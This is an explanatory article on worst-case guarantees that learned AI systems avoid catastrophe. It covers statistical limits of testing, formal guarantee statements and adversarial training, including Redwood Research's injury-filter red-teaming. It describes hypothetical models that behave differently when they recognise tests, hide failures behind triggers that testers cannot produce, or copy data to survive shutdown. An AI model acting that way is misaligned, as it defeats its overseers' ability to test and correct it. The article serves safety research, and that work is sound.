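# Worst-case guarantees that learned AI systems will avoid catastrophe

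## Why good average performance does not rule out catastrophe

A worst-case guarantee for an AI system is a justified claim that, over a stated range of situations, the system never fails catastrophically or does so with at most a stated tiny probability. Machine learning, the method behind almost all current AI systems, produces systems that do well on average but does not by itself provide such a guarantee. Developers also mostly check these systems by measuring averages. Good average performance is enough for most purposes, but not if a system is so powerful that one failure could do irreversible damage, because a system with a good average can still fail in this way.

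### What training minimises

A learned model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes an input (a photograph, a question, a robot's camera feed) and returns an output (a label, an answer, a movement). No programmer writes the rule that connects the two. Developers instead choose a loss function, which gives each output a score that is higher the worse the output is, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average score over a large collection of examples. If p(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and ℓ(x) is the model's loss on it, training aims at a low value of

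average loss = Σ p(x) ℓ(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs. This is average-case performance: how well a model does in expectation over a stated distribution of inputs. Worst-case performance is the largest ℓ(x) on any input that could occur, however improbable.

Average loss weights the loss on each input by that input's probability. Suppose the loss runs from 0 for a perfect output to 1 for the worst possible one. A model with an average loss of one in a thousand could be very slightly imperfect on every input, or it could be perfect on 999 inputs in a thousand and as bad as possible on the other one. The average does not constrain the model's behavior at all on inputs that have zero probability under the training distribution.

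Giving disasters an enormous loss does not reliably prevent them, because training uses a finite sample that may not contain any. A disaster that counts a billion times as much as an ordinary error will show up in the true average even at a probability of one in a billion, but nobody can compute the true average. A sample of ten million examples has only about a 1 percent chance of containing an input that turns up once in a billion. In the other 99 percent of cases, the penalty has no effect on training. Paul Christiano wrote in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) that without strong statistical assumptions, traditional machine learning typically has no means of reliably avoiding a catastrophe. Much of the later work on worst-case guarantees starts from his formulations.

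Good average performance does not rule out catastrophe in larger models either. Average loss falls quite predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters, a pattern known as scaling laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, cautions that steady gains in the average can hide disastrous failures in rare, safety-critical cases. Scaling laws leave this possibility open, but the warning is not evidence that large models do fail in this way, which is an empirical question.

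The sum also depends on p(x), which can change once the model is in use. A difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use is called a distribution shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, illustrates this with a hypothetical cleaning robot trained on factory floors. When moved to an office, the robot uses harsh chemicals or tries to wash a pet with soap. The paper's main concern is that models often make such errors with high confidence. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones but still gives its answers high confidence scores. Any safety check that relies on the model's own confidence, or on a second learned model with the same blind spot, can then fail without anyone noticing.

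### Catastrophe, and two ways of failing

For these guarantees, a catastrophe is an outcome so bad and irreversible that later correction cannot make up for it. In 2016, Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His deliberately ordinary example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The same definition applies to a system that runs a national power grid, where far more is at stake.

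In 2018 Christiano divided failures into benign and malign. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and behaves erratically, or in a way that an outside attacker can exploit. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but applies its abilities towards a harmful result. Christiano compared benign failures to security vulnerabilities. They create openings for harm without pushing the world in any particular direction, and he thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. Malign failures systematically favour whatever the system is pursuing at the expense of what people value, and he regarded them as dangerous even in a world with no other hazardous technology. He also thought them less likely than benign failures, and possibly avoidable even in the worst case.

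A benign failure, one caused by incompetence, can still be catastrophic. Amodei and colleagues describe an agent that wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of electricity and overloads the grid to supply it. A guarantee against malign failure alone, which is roughly what Christiano hoped for, would therefore not cover some catastrophes.

Christiano acknowledged that the line between the two kinds can also blur. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches through every available plan for the one that best fits the prediction. The prediction is slightly off, which is a benign mistake. But a powerful search will select exactly those plans where the prediction differs from what the person really wants, and the system will then competently pursue the wrong goal. He hoped to sharpen the distinction by aiming for corrigible systems, meaning systems that leave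 people able to correct them, rather than systems that try to find the best possible action. He called this hope highly speculative.

In most proposals, an overseer, who is a person or a person aided by AI, decides which of a model's outputs count as malign or catastrophic. Christiano thought worst-case methods were far more likely to work if the overseer is significantly smarter than the model being trained. He hoped to achieve this through amplification, in which a person working with AI assistance becomes a more capable judge than either would be alone. He suspected that other safety researchers were pessimistic about reliability partly because they pictured a model much smarter than anyone checking it.

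### Low stakes and high stakes

How much a rare error matters depends on whether there is time to correct it. In a later essay, *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano defined a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. Distribution shift then does little harm. When the inputs change, the model makes bad decisions only until developers collect the new cases and retrain it, and each of those decisions matters little.

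Christiano stated the low-stakes goal formally. Over T decisions, the system should end up within about ρd√T of the total utility that an aligned model would have achieved. Here ρ is the most that any single decision can change expected utility, assuming the system behaves well from then on, and d is the number of decisions made before developers can retrain on new data. The average shortfall per decision is ρd/√T, which shrinks as T grows. With ρ at 1 and d at 100, it is about 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. But if a single decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake, and a system could lose all of it and still meet the bound. Standard training also has a proven bound of this form only for convex losses (bowl-shaped functions with no misleading low points), which neural networks do not have. Christiano argued informally that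 neural networks would behave similarly.

The low-stakes assumption is demanding because it requires that no AI system be able to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people before retraining takes effect. A situation that meets it can still be unsafe. Christiano pointed out that where people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, things might get worse through thousands of small changes, none of them alarming.

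Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) drew the same distinction in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, between a low-stakes regime, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average-case performance, and a high-stakes regime, where catastrophic outcomes are possible and the aim is to avoid worst-case failures. In the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credited Christiano with the underlying idea that alignment has two main parts, judging behaviour that is hard to judge and avoiding catastrophes. Christiano wrote in *Low stakes alignment* that he chose to work on the low-stakes problem first partly because researchers know how to define it but do not quite know how to formulate the problem of catastrophes.

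### How much a clean test record proves

A developer in a high-stakes setting cannot rule out catastrophic failure by running a model many times and releasing it only if it never fails, because some failures may be too rare to appear in the tests.

Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so large that this chance is below 5 percent, a clean record would have been a surprise, and statisticians rule out such values of p at 95 percent confidence. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large n gives

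p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of operations. They credited the formula to Hanley and recommended it for series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3 percent, but can't rule out a lower one.

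If an AI model completes ten million tests without a failure, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is at most about three in ten million. At that rate, a billion uses would still produce about 300 failures. The true rate may be zero, but the tests cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that would fail 300 times. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure, and a model at that limit would still have a 63 percent chance of failing at least once. To show that the chance of any failure is below 1 percent, the developer would need about 300 billion such tests.

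Real evaluations are often too small to reveal rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) observes that a model often receives orders of magnitude more queries in deployment than in evaluation, so an evaluation can miss failures even when its queries resemble the real ones. More realistic queries make an evaluation more representative but don't make up for its small size. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses de-identified ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5-series models will misbehave after launch. These test inputs are about as close to real use as a developer can get, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that direct evaluation of this kind still has limited statistical resolution for sufficiently rare behaviours.

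The 3/n rule also assumes that whoever marks the tests recognises any failure they see. The developer must also fix the number of tests in advance and run them all on one unchanging system, which is not how developers work in practice. Suppose a model's failure rate is exactly 3/n, which gives it a 5 percent chance of passing a round of n tests without a failure. If the developer patches the model after each failed round and the patches do nothing, the chance of at least one failure-free round in twenty is about 64 percent.

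In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address when to stop testing. They assume that developers can fix the kinds of failure they have already seen, and they bound the probability that the next session will bring a new kind. Their bound holds at every moment simultaneously, so a developer can check it repeatedly and stop testing whenever it falls below a chosen threshold. This is an improvement for failures that are tolerable once, but a catastrophe is not tolerable even once. The method is also subject to the 3/n rule. If n test sessions have produced no failures, the probability that the next one will bring an unseen kind of failure equals the failure rate, and no valid 95 percent bound on that rate can be much below 3/n.

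All of this assumes that inputs in testing and in use come from the same distribution. If instead some inputs are more common in use, but none by more than a factor of k, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing, and the limit rises from 3/n to 3k/n. With ten million clean tests and k equal to 10, a billion uses could bring 3,000 failures. The full tenfold increase occurs only if the failures are among the inputs that became ten times more common. This might not often happen by chance, but people who want a model to fail will look for inputs that cause failures and use them repeatedly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* gives the example of many different attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas.

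If an input occurs in use but never in testing, k is infinite and the clean record supports no bound. This could happen through evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, testing leaves out exactly the situations that matter. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* includes experiments on whether models recognise simulated deployment as a test less often than they recognise handcrafted tests.

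The standard statistical correction for distribution shift is to weight each example by p*(x)/p₀(x). Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this assumes the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same, which nobody can check without labelled data from the new setting. They also noted that the weighted estimate varies wildly unless the two distributions are close. Weighting also doesn't help when catastrophes are so rare that the tests contain no failures, because the corrected estimate is still zero. Li and colleagues extend their bound to cases where testers sample from a different distribution, but only if the shift is known.

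### Christiano's statement of the problem

In February 2017, Christiano listed reliability first among three research directions for alignment, followed by learning good training objectives and amplification. He wrote that ordinary algorithms produce models that can behave arbitrarily badly outside the training distribution and on a small part of it. He thought the problem was well recognised and very hard, but neglected because most machine learning researchers work on improving performance.

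He set three demanding conditions for any solution. It should be secure, working even if nature behaves like an adversary, and the case for it should rest on argument and analysis as well as on trials that happened to go well. It should be competitive, nearly as efficient as the best unsafe system, since otherwise whoever accepts the most risk will build the most efficient systems. And it should be scalable, continuing to work as the underlying learning becomes more powerful. He asked that a system never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. He did not ask for good performance on every input, because he considered that impossible.

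An early reader objected that a worst-case guarantee might be more than safety requires. Researchers could spend years without finding either a method they know to be robust or a proof that none exists, while the systems people actually build turn out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically. The objection has some force, because a system can be safe without a guarantee. But it doesn't provide a way to tell beforehand whether those systems are robust enough, and the 3/n rule shows how little testing can help.

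A year later, in February 2018, Christiano wrote that the difficulty of optimising worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons why aligning the "prosaic" AI he studied might prove impossible, if the empirical facts also turned out unfavourably. By "prosaic" he meant advanced AI built with existing machine learning techniques and no new insight into how intelligence works. A powerful system could do irreversible damage quickly, so an average-case guarantee on the training distribution would not be enough, and it was not clear that any amount of searching for failures would make up the difference. He gave the example of a search in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A thousandfold increase in effort would then find only about ten more failures, and others would still appear in the world, which is far more complex than any training procedure.

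He still thought the problem could be solved, and he named three approaches. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. Verification means looking for a certificate, a checkable proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Transparency means looking inside the model to learn under what conditions it would turn malign. All three seemed very difficult to him, but he had seen no convincing reason why any of them must fail, and he expected them to work best together.

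Some researchers have since tried to define a guarantee against catastrophe precisely and to achieve it. Their methods include adversarial search, proofs about a network or about a model of the world around it, learners that ask for help, and deducing the probability of catastrophe from a network's structure, as in Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Others would measure and reduce the risk without seeking a guarantee, and still others expect more capable systems to avoid catastrophe by themselves.

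## What a formal guarantee would have to state

A formal guarantee against catastrophe has to specify five things: the object it covers, the range of situations, the definition of catastrophe, the tolerated probability of one, and the performance that the system must keep. Nobody has yet specified all five in a way that is precise and fits a real AI system. In *My research methodology*, an essay on how he searches for alignment methods, Christiano called his problem statement "incredibly imprecise", although he felt that some precise problem lay behind it.

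Suppose a company lets an AI assistant issue commands on its servers. The assistant reads staff requests, log files and web pages, and it restarts programs, installs updates, and copies and deletes files. It could do irreversible harm by destroying the company's records and every backup.

A guarantee could cover a fixed model, a training procedure or a deployed system. A guarantee about a fixed model no longer applies once developers retrain the model. A guarantee about a training procedure covers every model it produces, perhaps with an allowance for unlucky runs. Christiano was looking for this kind. A guarantee about a deployed system covers the model together with its permissions, its filters and the people who supervise it. This can be easier to give, since an assistant whose account has no right to delete backups cannot delete them directly, whatever the model outputs. But it also has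 to cover failures that no single output reveals. For example, two copies of an assistant that is allowed to delete backups might each delete one of the last two, though either deletion alone would have been harmless.

### Never, or almost never

The simplest candidate is a ban on catastrophic outputs:

there is no input x in X with C(M(x)) = 1.

Here M(x) is the output of model M on input x, and X is the range of situations. C is a catastrophe detector, a human or automated procedure that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. For the server assistant, x is everything it has read so far and M(x) is its next command.

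A command to erase a disk is routine on a test machine but disastrous on the machine that holds the records, so C has to take into account the input as well as the command. X is harder to settle. If it contains every text the assistant could read, it includes forged logs that make the machine with the records look like a test machine. An assistant that erases the disk after reading such a log destroys the records, even though its decision was reasonable given the evidence it had. Whoever states the guarantee has to either exclude the forged logs from X or count the erasure as a failure.

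"Never" is also too strong for most language models if taken literally. They normally pick each word at random, and every word in the vocabulary has at least a tiny chance of being picked, so any command could follow any input. Developers can switch off the randomness or block unlikely words. Christiano still expected that a model would probably keep some chance of behaving malignly on any given input, and that developers would need a way to make that chance small enough at each step.

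The natural repair is to allow a small probability of failure:

Pr[C(x, M(x)) = 1] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D,

where D is a probability distribution over inputs and ε is the tolerated probability. The developer now has to choose D, which may not match the inputs in use, and has to decide what ε counts. Suppose a thousand companies use the assistant and it issues 10,000 commands a day in each. That makes 3.65 billion commands a year. An ε of one in a billion per command sounds strict, but it permits three or four catastrophes a year. To keep the chance of any catastrophe in a year below 1 percent, ε would have to be about three in a trillion.

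*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) removes this ambiguity by scoring the whole run. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before, the chance of getting through all T rounds is the product μ₁μ₂…μ_T, which the learner tries to make large. Nobody observes μₜ itself, only whether a catastrophe occurred. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same measure and requires the learner's total shortfall relative to a trusted mentor over T rounds to approach zero as T grows. A total that grows like √T, as in Christiano's low-stakes bound, would not be good enough, since it could mean a thousand catastrophes in a million commands.

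*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that develops Christiano's ideas, concludes, as with the 3/n rule, that heavy use calls for even heavier testing. It makes the pessimistic assumption that every possible failure rate is equally likely before testing. If a model then completes n independent steps without failing, the chance of at least one failure in the next m steps is m/(n + m + 1). After ten million test commands without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next ten million is about a half, and a thousand companies would issue that many commands in a single day.

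### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano's 2016 framework, learning with catastrophes, covers the learning process and performance as well as the finished model. An agent works through a series of episodes, such as maintenance jobs for the server assistant. Each episode produces a transcript τ, the full record of what the agent observed and did, and a reward r between 0 and 1. During training, developers can run the catastrophe detector on any transcript, including invented ones, so training can begin before the assistant has worked on a server. During a real job there is no time to run it. The learner fails outright if any real job produces a catastrophic transcript.

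Two numbers describe how good a learner is: the probability that it fails catastrophically, and its total reward if it does not. Christiano described the target in words. In symbols, let Π be a class of policies (rules for choosing actions), and let Π₀ contain those that never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever their surroundings do. In the online version, where every episode counts from the start, a successful learner satisfies

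Pr[C(τₖ) = 1 for some k ≤ K] ≤ δ, and

total reward over K episodes ≥ (total reward of the best policy in Π₀) − R(K),

where δ is the tolerated probability for the whole run and R(K) is small compared with K. In the batch version the learner first gets a large number of practice episodes, in which neither catastrophes nor low rewards count against it. Only its reward and its probability of catastrophe afterwards matter. An assistant that learns on the company's live servers from the first day needs the online version, while one that trains on simulated servers before release needs only the batch version.

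Christiano wanted the detector to mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people have a right to expect it to cope. The second condition would excuse an assistant that fell for an impossibly good forgery. The first condition is essential because the framework assumes that Π₀ is not empty. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that it would be empty if the detector looked only at outcomes and the surroundings could do anything. For example, a fire can destroy the records and all the backups regardless of what the assistant does. The detector therefore has to judge decisions, so someone has to define a catastrophically bad decision and a plausible observation. Christiano defined neither precisely. He wanted an AI-assisted overseer as the judge, because a powerful system's worst actions may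 look harmless to an unaided person.

With unlimited calls to the detector, a developer could solve the problem by running the agent in every possible environment before each episode. Whenever the detector found a catastrophic transcript, the developer would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. For a competent learner this process would end, because the number of corrections is at most the time it takes to learn the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes. But if the assistant reads a thousand words on a job, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible texts to try. Adversarial training replaces this exhaustive search with a second model that looks for failures.

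### Conditions on reasoning and on consequences

The same command can come from very different reasoning. If the assistant copies the customer database to a machine outside the company, it may be following the backup policy, or it may be collecting what it needs to keep running after staff shut it down. A detector that sees only the command cannot tell these apart. A guarantee could instead restrict the reasoning:

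for every x in X, A(M, x) = 1,

where A examines the model's internal computation on x and returns 1 if it is acceptable.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts two conditions from Christiano for a notion of acceptability. People should be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward, and requiring acceptability should not make a hard task much harder. The essay suggests that acceptability might include corrigibility, non-deception or myopia (concern only with the immediate task), which mostly depend on how a model reaches its outputs. It then bases a training penalty on this idea.

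These conditions describe what a good A would achieve but do not define A. Nobody can yet write down which patterns in a network's internal numbers amount to deception. The restriction also leaves out some catastrophes by design, because the essay counts an honest mistake as acceptable. For example, an assistant that erases a company's records because it confused two server names would still have reasoned acceptably.

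A guarantee can also concern consequences. Let W be a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, and let H mark the harmful outcomes. The condition is then

Pr[H(o) = 1] ≤ ε, for outcomes o that W predicts when the system follows policy π.

H can refer directly to what the company cares about, such as whether any copy of the records survives, so it covers the case where two assistants each delete one backup. But the guarantee holds only inside W. If the two backups sit on the same physical disk and W treats them as separate, a valid proof that one of them will survive can still be wrong about the company. Some researchers want to prove such bounds for real systems, and their case depends on how accurate W can be.

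H also needs a definition. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define catastrophe by comparing a system's performance with two baselines, rather than by listing disasters. The upper baseline is the best expected value a policy can achieve with no information about its environment or what its designer wants. They compare such a policy to an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the best expected value when a highly capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

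This definition is precise, but its threshold applies to an expected value, so it has the same weakness as average loss. Suppose values run from −1 to 1, the upper baseline is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. A system with a 70 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.9 and a 30 percent chance of the worst possible outcome has an expected value of 0.33, so its performance does not count as catastrophic. The definition suits Marklund and colleagues' aim of showing when catastrophe is likely, but a worst-case guarantee would have to apply the threshold to individual outcomes.

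### Why usefulness has to be in the statement

A system that does nothing satisfies most of these conditions. Christiano remarked that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI system, since one can build a spreadsheet instead. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explicitly counts failing to do anything interesting as acceptable. Marklund and colleagues note that an electricity utility whose superintelligent coding agent does nothing keeps the value of running the grid as it does today. In Plaut's model (*Learning When Not to Learn*, 2025), an agent can always abstain for a reward of exactly 0, while the reward for acting is at most 1 and has no lower limit, so an agent that always abstains is perfectly safe but earns nothing.

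A guarantee that does not mention performance is trivial where people can carry on without the system, because the system can meet it by doing nothing. In other settings, inaction is unsafe. For example, if an assistant has sole charge of a company's defences and ignores an intruder, the company could lose its records.

How much performance a guarantee should demand depends on what the agent is compared with. *Learning with catastrophes* compares it with the best policy that never acts catastrophically, so a timid agent passes if every such policy is timid. Christiano's demand for competitiveness is harder to meet because it compares the agent with the best unsafe system anyone could build. He would count a method as successful if the extra resources needed for safety, as a share of all resources, fell towards zero as systems grew more powerful. In *My research methodology* he rejects a proposed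 training algorithm if he can tell any plausible story in which it is uncompetitive or produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He gave himself a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method that passes this test. Even then he did not expect a literal proof of safety, only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, fill in more of the blanks than most. They prove one theorem about capability and one about safety for the same learning agent, which can hand control to trusted mentors. The capability theorem implies that, at all but a vanishing share of time steps, the agent does about as well as the best mentor or better. In the safety theorem, a catastrophe is any event E that a computer program can recognise from the record of what has happened. If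 K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest such program, the agent's own choices never trigger E before a mentor does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + c),

where c is a constant and L is the size of the worst loss that the agent considers possible. The designers do not have to write E down, because one value of L covers every sufficiently simple event at once.

Each additional bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the required L, and a larger L makes the agent more cautious. The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events. If the server assistant were such an agent, it could not be the first to carry out a brilliant repair that a short program can recognise. It would match the mentors' performance but might not be competitive in Christiano's sense. The agent is not computable, so nobody can run it as defined.

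### A failure that search cannot find

A guarantee can also be impossible to establish by testing. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a published number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large, unpublished primes. Suppose the server assistant destroys the records if its input contains those primes, and behaves perfectly otherwise. A computer can check almost instantly whether two numbers multiply to RSA-2048, but nobody is known to be able to find the primes. Even an adversary who understands the assistant completely therefore cannot produce an input that makes it misbehave. If someone eventually publishes the primes, the assistant may read them on a web page and destroy the records.

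This assistant violates the ban on catastrophic outputs because the bad input exists. It may satisfy the probabilistic condition for years, until publication changes D. A condition on its reasoning would rule it out immediately if A could recognise the check inside the network. Christiano later proposed letting the adversary describe a bad input without constructing it.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* generalises the example to any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce. A more ordinary trigger is the date, because a model that has read a lot of web text can often tell whether an input was written after its training. A model might also misbehave only on a text that SHA-512, a standard hash function, turns into a string of zeros. Such a text probably exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can say for certain whether this model is safe.

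Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a related result about programs that an AI assistant writes. A gatekeeper reads each program and must decide whether it could ever perform a forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. One program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is unsolved, is true. It passed every test of up to a million steps. More generally, a gatekeeper who watches a program for long enough will catch any violation, but no set of rules backed by finite, checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

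A time limit makes the question answerable, but any checker that is always right must take essentially the whole limit on some program. Requirements of usefulness are even harder to certify. If a program must eventually answer every request, no procedure can reliably confirm either compliance or violation. If each request has a deadline, a single missed deadline proves a violation. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property over an unlimited range of inputs.

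These theorems concern a checker that has to work for all programs. A developer needs to check only one system and can build it to be easy to check. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction came from adversarial cases and was not typical. Checking a network that takes inputs of limited length and runs for a fixed number of steps is also a finite problem, and the difficulty is the amount of computation it requires. The stronger result applies to the server assistant when it writes and runs scripts, because those scripts are arbitrary programs.

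### Leaving a wide margin

Christiano hoped that avoiding catastrophe would be much easier than being right on every input. An image classifier that must label every slightly altered picture correctly has to match a very intricate boundary, and he guessed that this takes a larger network than labelling most pictures correctly. A system that must avoid irreversible harm can stay far from the boundary between safe and harmful actions, so it does not need to match it exactly. For example, the line between safe deletions and those that would ruin a company may be complicated, but an assistant that never deletes anything without a tested backup stays well clear of it, although the backups use some disk space.

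The hope is that a model can do its task and keep a wide margin without much extra difficulty, and that developers can train for this. On the first point, Christiano argued that a property needs little of a model's capacity if it is easy to satisfy, for instance if a random network has it or if every network has a close neighbour with it, while the task itself takes up almost all of that capacity. The same idea makes the job easier for Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, which does not have to classify every program. A checkable list is enough if it contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. The list can leave out safe programs that nobody needs.

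One critic replied that a wide margin is incompatible with using AI for large tasks such as preventing nuclear war. In such tasks, avoiding catastrophe is part of all the system's reasoning, and splitting the task into many small decisions does not help if the same mistaken belief corrupts many of them. The server assistant faces a mild version of this problem during a serious intrusion, when it may have to wipe machines quickly without testing the backups. The margin seems to place little burden on routine maintenance, but the objection seems right about work that consists largely of irreversible actions.

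Another critic questioned whether any statement of the form "high average performance and no catastrophe" captures what people want. Such a statement roughly scores a policy by its average performance minus its worst catastrophe on any single input. Some goals don't fit this form, such as having several copies of a system arrive at the same place, because no copy's action is good or bad by itself. Christiano answered that avoiding catastrophe was only supposed to stop a few decisions from mattering enormously more than the rest, and that this kind of coordination was a separate problem.

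The second part of the hope depends on distinguishing models that keep a wide margin on every input from models that would fail catastrophically on some input. An assistant that would fail only when given the factors of RSA-2048, which developers cannot compute, may keep the same margin as a safe assistant on every input that developers can produce.

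## Searching for failures and training them away

In adversarial training, an attacker (a person or a program) deliberately looks for a model's failures, and developers then train the model on them. This way, developers do not have to wait for rare failures to turn up in random tests.

Ordinary training would almost never include a one-in-a-billion failure, but an attacker who finds one can show it to the model a thousand times. Ziegler and colleagues argue that if the attacks cover the catastrophic inputs well enough, training will push the model away from catastrophic behaviour in general. The method doesn't need a formal definition of catastrophe, only an overseer who can recognise a failure. Ziegler said in his AXRP interview that safety research will eventually have to face such fuzzy tasks, about which nobody can write a proof or a program. The overseer can be slow and expensive because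 the checking happens only during training. People might closely check tens of thousands of outputs then, but not the hundreds of millions produced in use. The finished model needs no extra computation to run, so the method could meet Christiano's demand that a safe system be competitive.

### The attacker and the training loop

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the standard objective, which they credit to Madry and colleagues. Training looks for parameters θ that achieve

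min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of ℓ(M(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with every δᵢ no larger than b.

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is the correct output for it, and δᵢ is the attacker's change to the example. The attacker chooses δᵢ to make the loss as large as possible, and training adjusts θ to make that largest loss small. If b is zero, this is ordinary training. The formula still sums over i, so the method minimises the average, across training examples, of the worst loss near each one.

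With images, an attacking program calculates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. It changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss, trims the total change to at most size b, and repeats. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to do better on the altered image. A barely visible change doesn't change what the image shows, so the original label still applies and nobody has to check it.

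Preventing catastrophe requires the attacker to search the whole range of situations, because an input that leads the server assistant to destroy a company's records may be unlike anything in its training data. An overseer then has to judge each result. Text also cannot be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. Developers therefore often work in rounds. They train a model, let people or other models attack it, label the results, add the confirmed failures to the training data and start again.

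A successful attack proves that the model can fail, but an unsuccessful one proves much less. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a post on the machine learning security blog cleverhans, explains that testing gives a lower bound on a system's failure rate, while a security guarantee needs an upper bound. A model that withstands a limited search may still fail under a more extensive one. By the 3/n rule, if ten thousand independent attempts by one attacker all fail, further attempts of the same kind probably succeed at most about three times in ten thousand, but this bound doesn't apply to attacks that use a different method.

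### Finding rare failures cheaply

Searching for failures can take far fewer episodes than random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested learned agents in two simulations. In one, the agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The median humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Random testing would have needed more episodes than training did to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single fall.

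Falls this rare provide too few examples to train a program to predict them. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained their predictor on records of earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. Their search drew a batch of random starting positions, ran the agent from the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed. In the median case, it needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing in the driving task and 3,100 times fewer in the humanoid task. The expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The predictor also reduced the testing needed to estimate how often the agents failed.

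The method relies on early versions of the agent failing in ways related to how the final version fails. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability of the form g(x)h(θ), where g(x) measures how difficult the situation is and h(θ) measures how weak the agent is. An early agent that fails a hundred times as often as the final one then provides a hundred times as many examples to learn g from. But the predictor learns nothing about failures that only the final agent can produce. A malign failure could be one of these, because a system may need its full abilities to carry it out.

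Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search that replayed every starting position from which the agent had failed in training. For one humanoid agent, this search found no failures, although random testing showed that some existed. The agent had learned to handle those particular positions without becoming reliable in general. Retraining an agent on the failures an attacker finds may likewise fix only those failures.

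### Redwood Research's injury filter

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at the safety organisation Redwood Research carried out the full process of searching for failures and training them away. They used a language model that read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The "catastrophe" was a sentence that introduced a new physical injury to a character. They trained a second, smaller model as a filter, without retraining the model that wrote the sentences. The filter scored each proposed sentence from 0 to 1 for injury, and the system kept proposing sentences until one scored below a threshold.

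The attackers were mostly hired contractors, who tried to write injurious passages that scored below 0.05. The first round of attacks added 1,492 labelled passages to the training data. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased passages found earlier, which added 12,514 more. For the third round, the team built a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. This round added 4,904 passages.

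Three rounds of adversarial training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure in the filter, but they could still find failures. The average rose from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool, and from 13 minutes to 26 with it.

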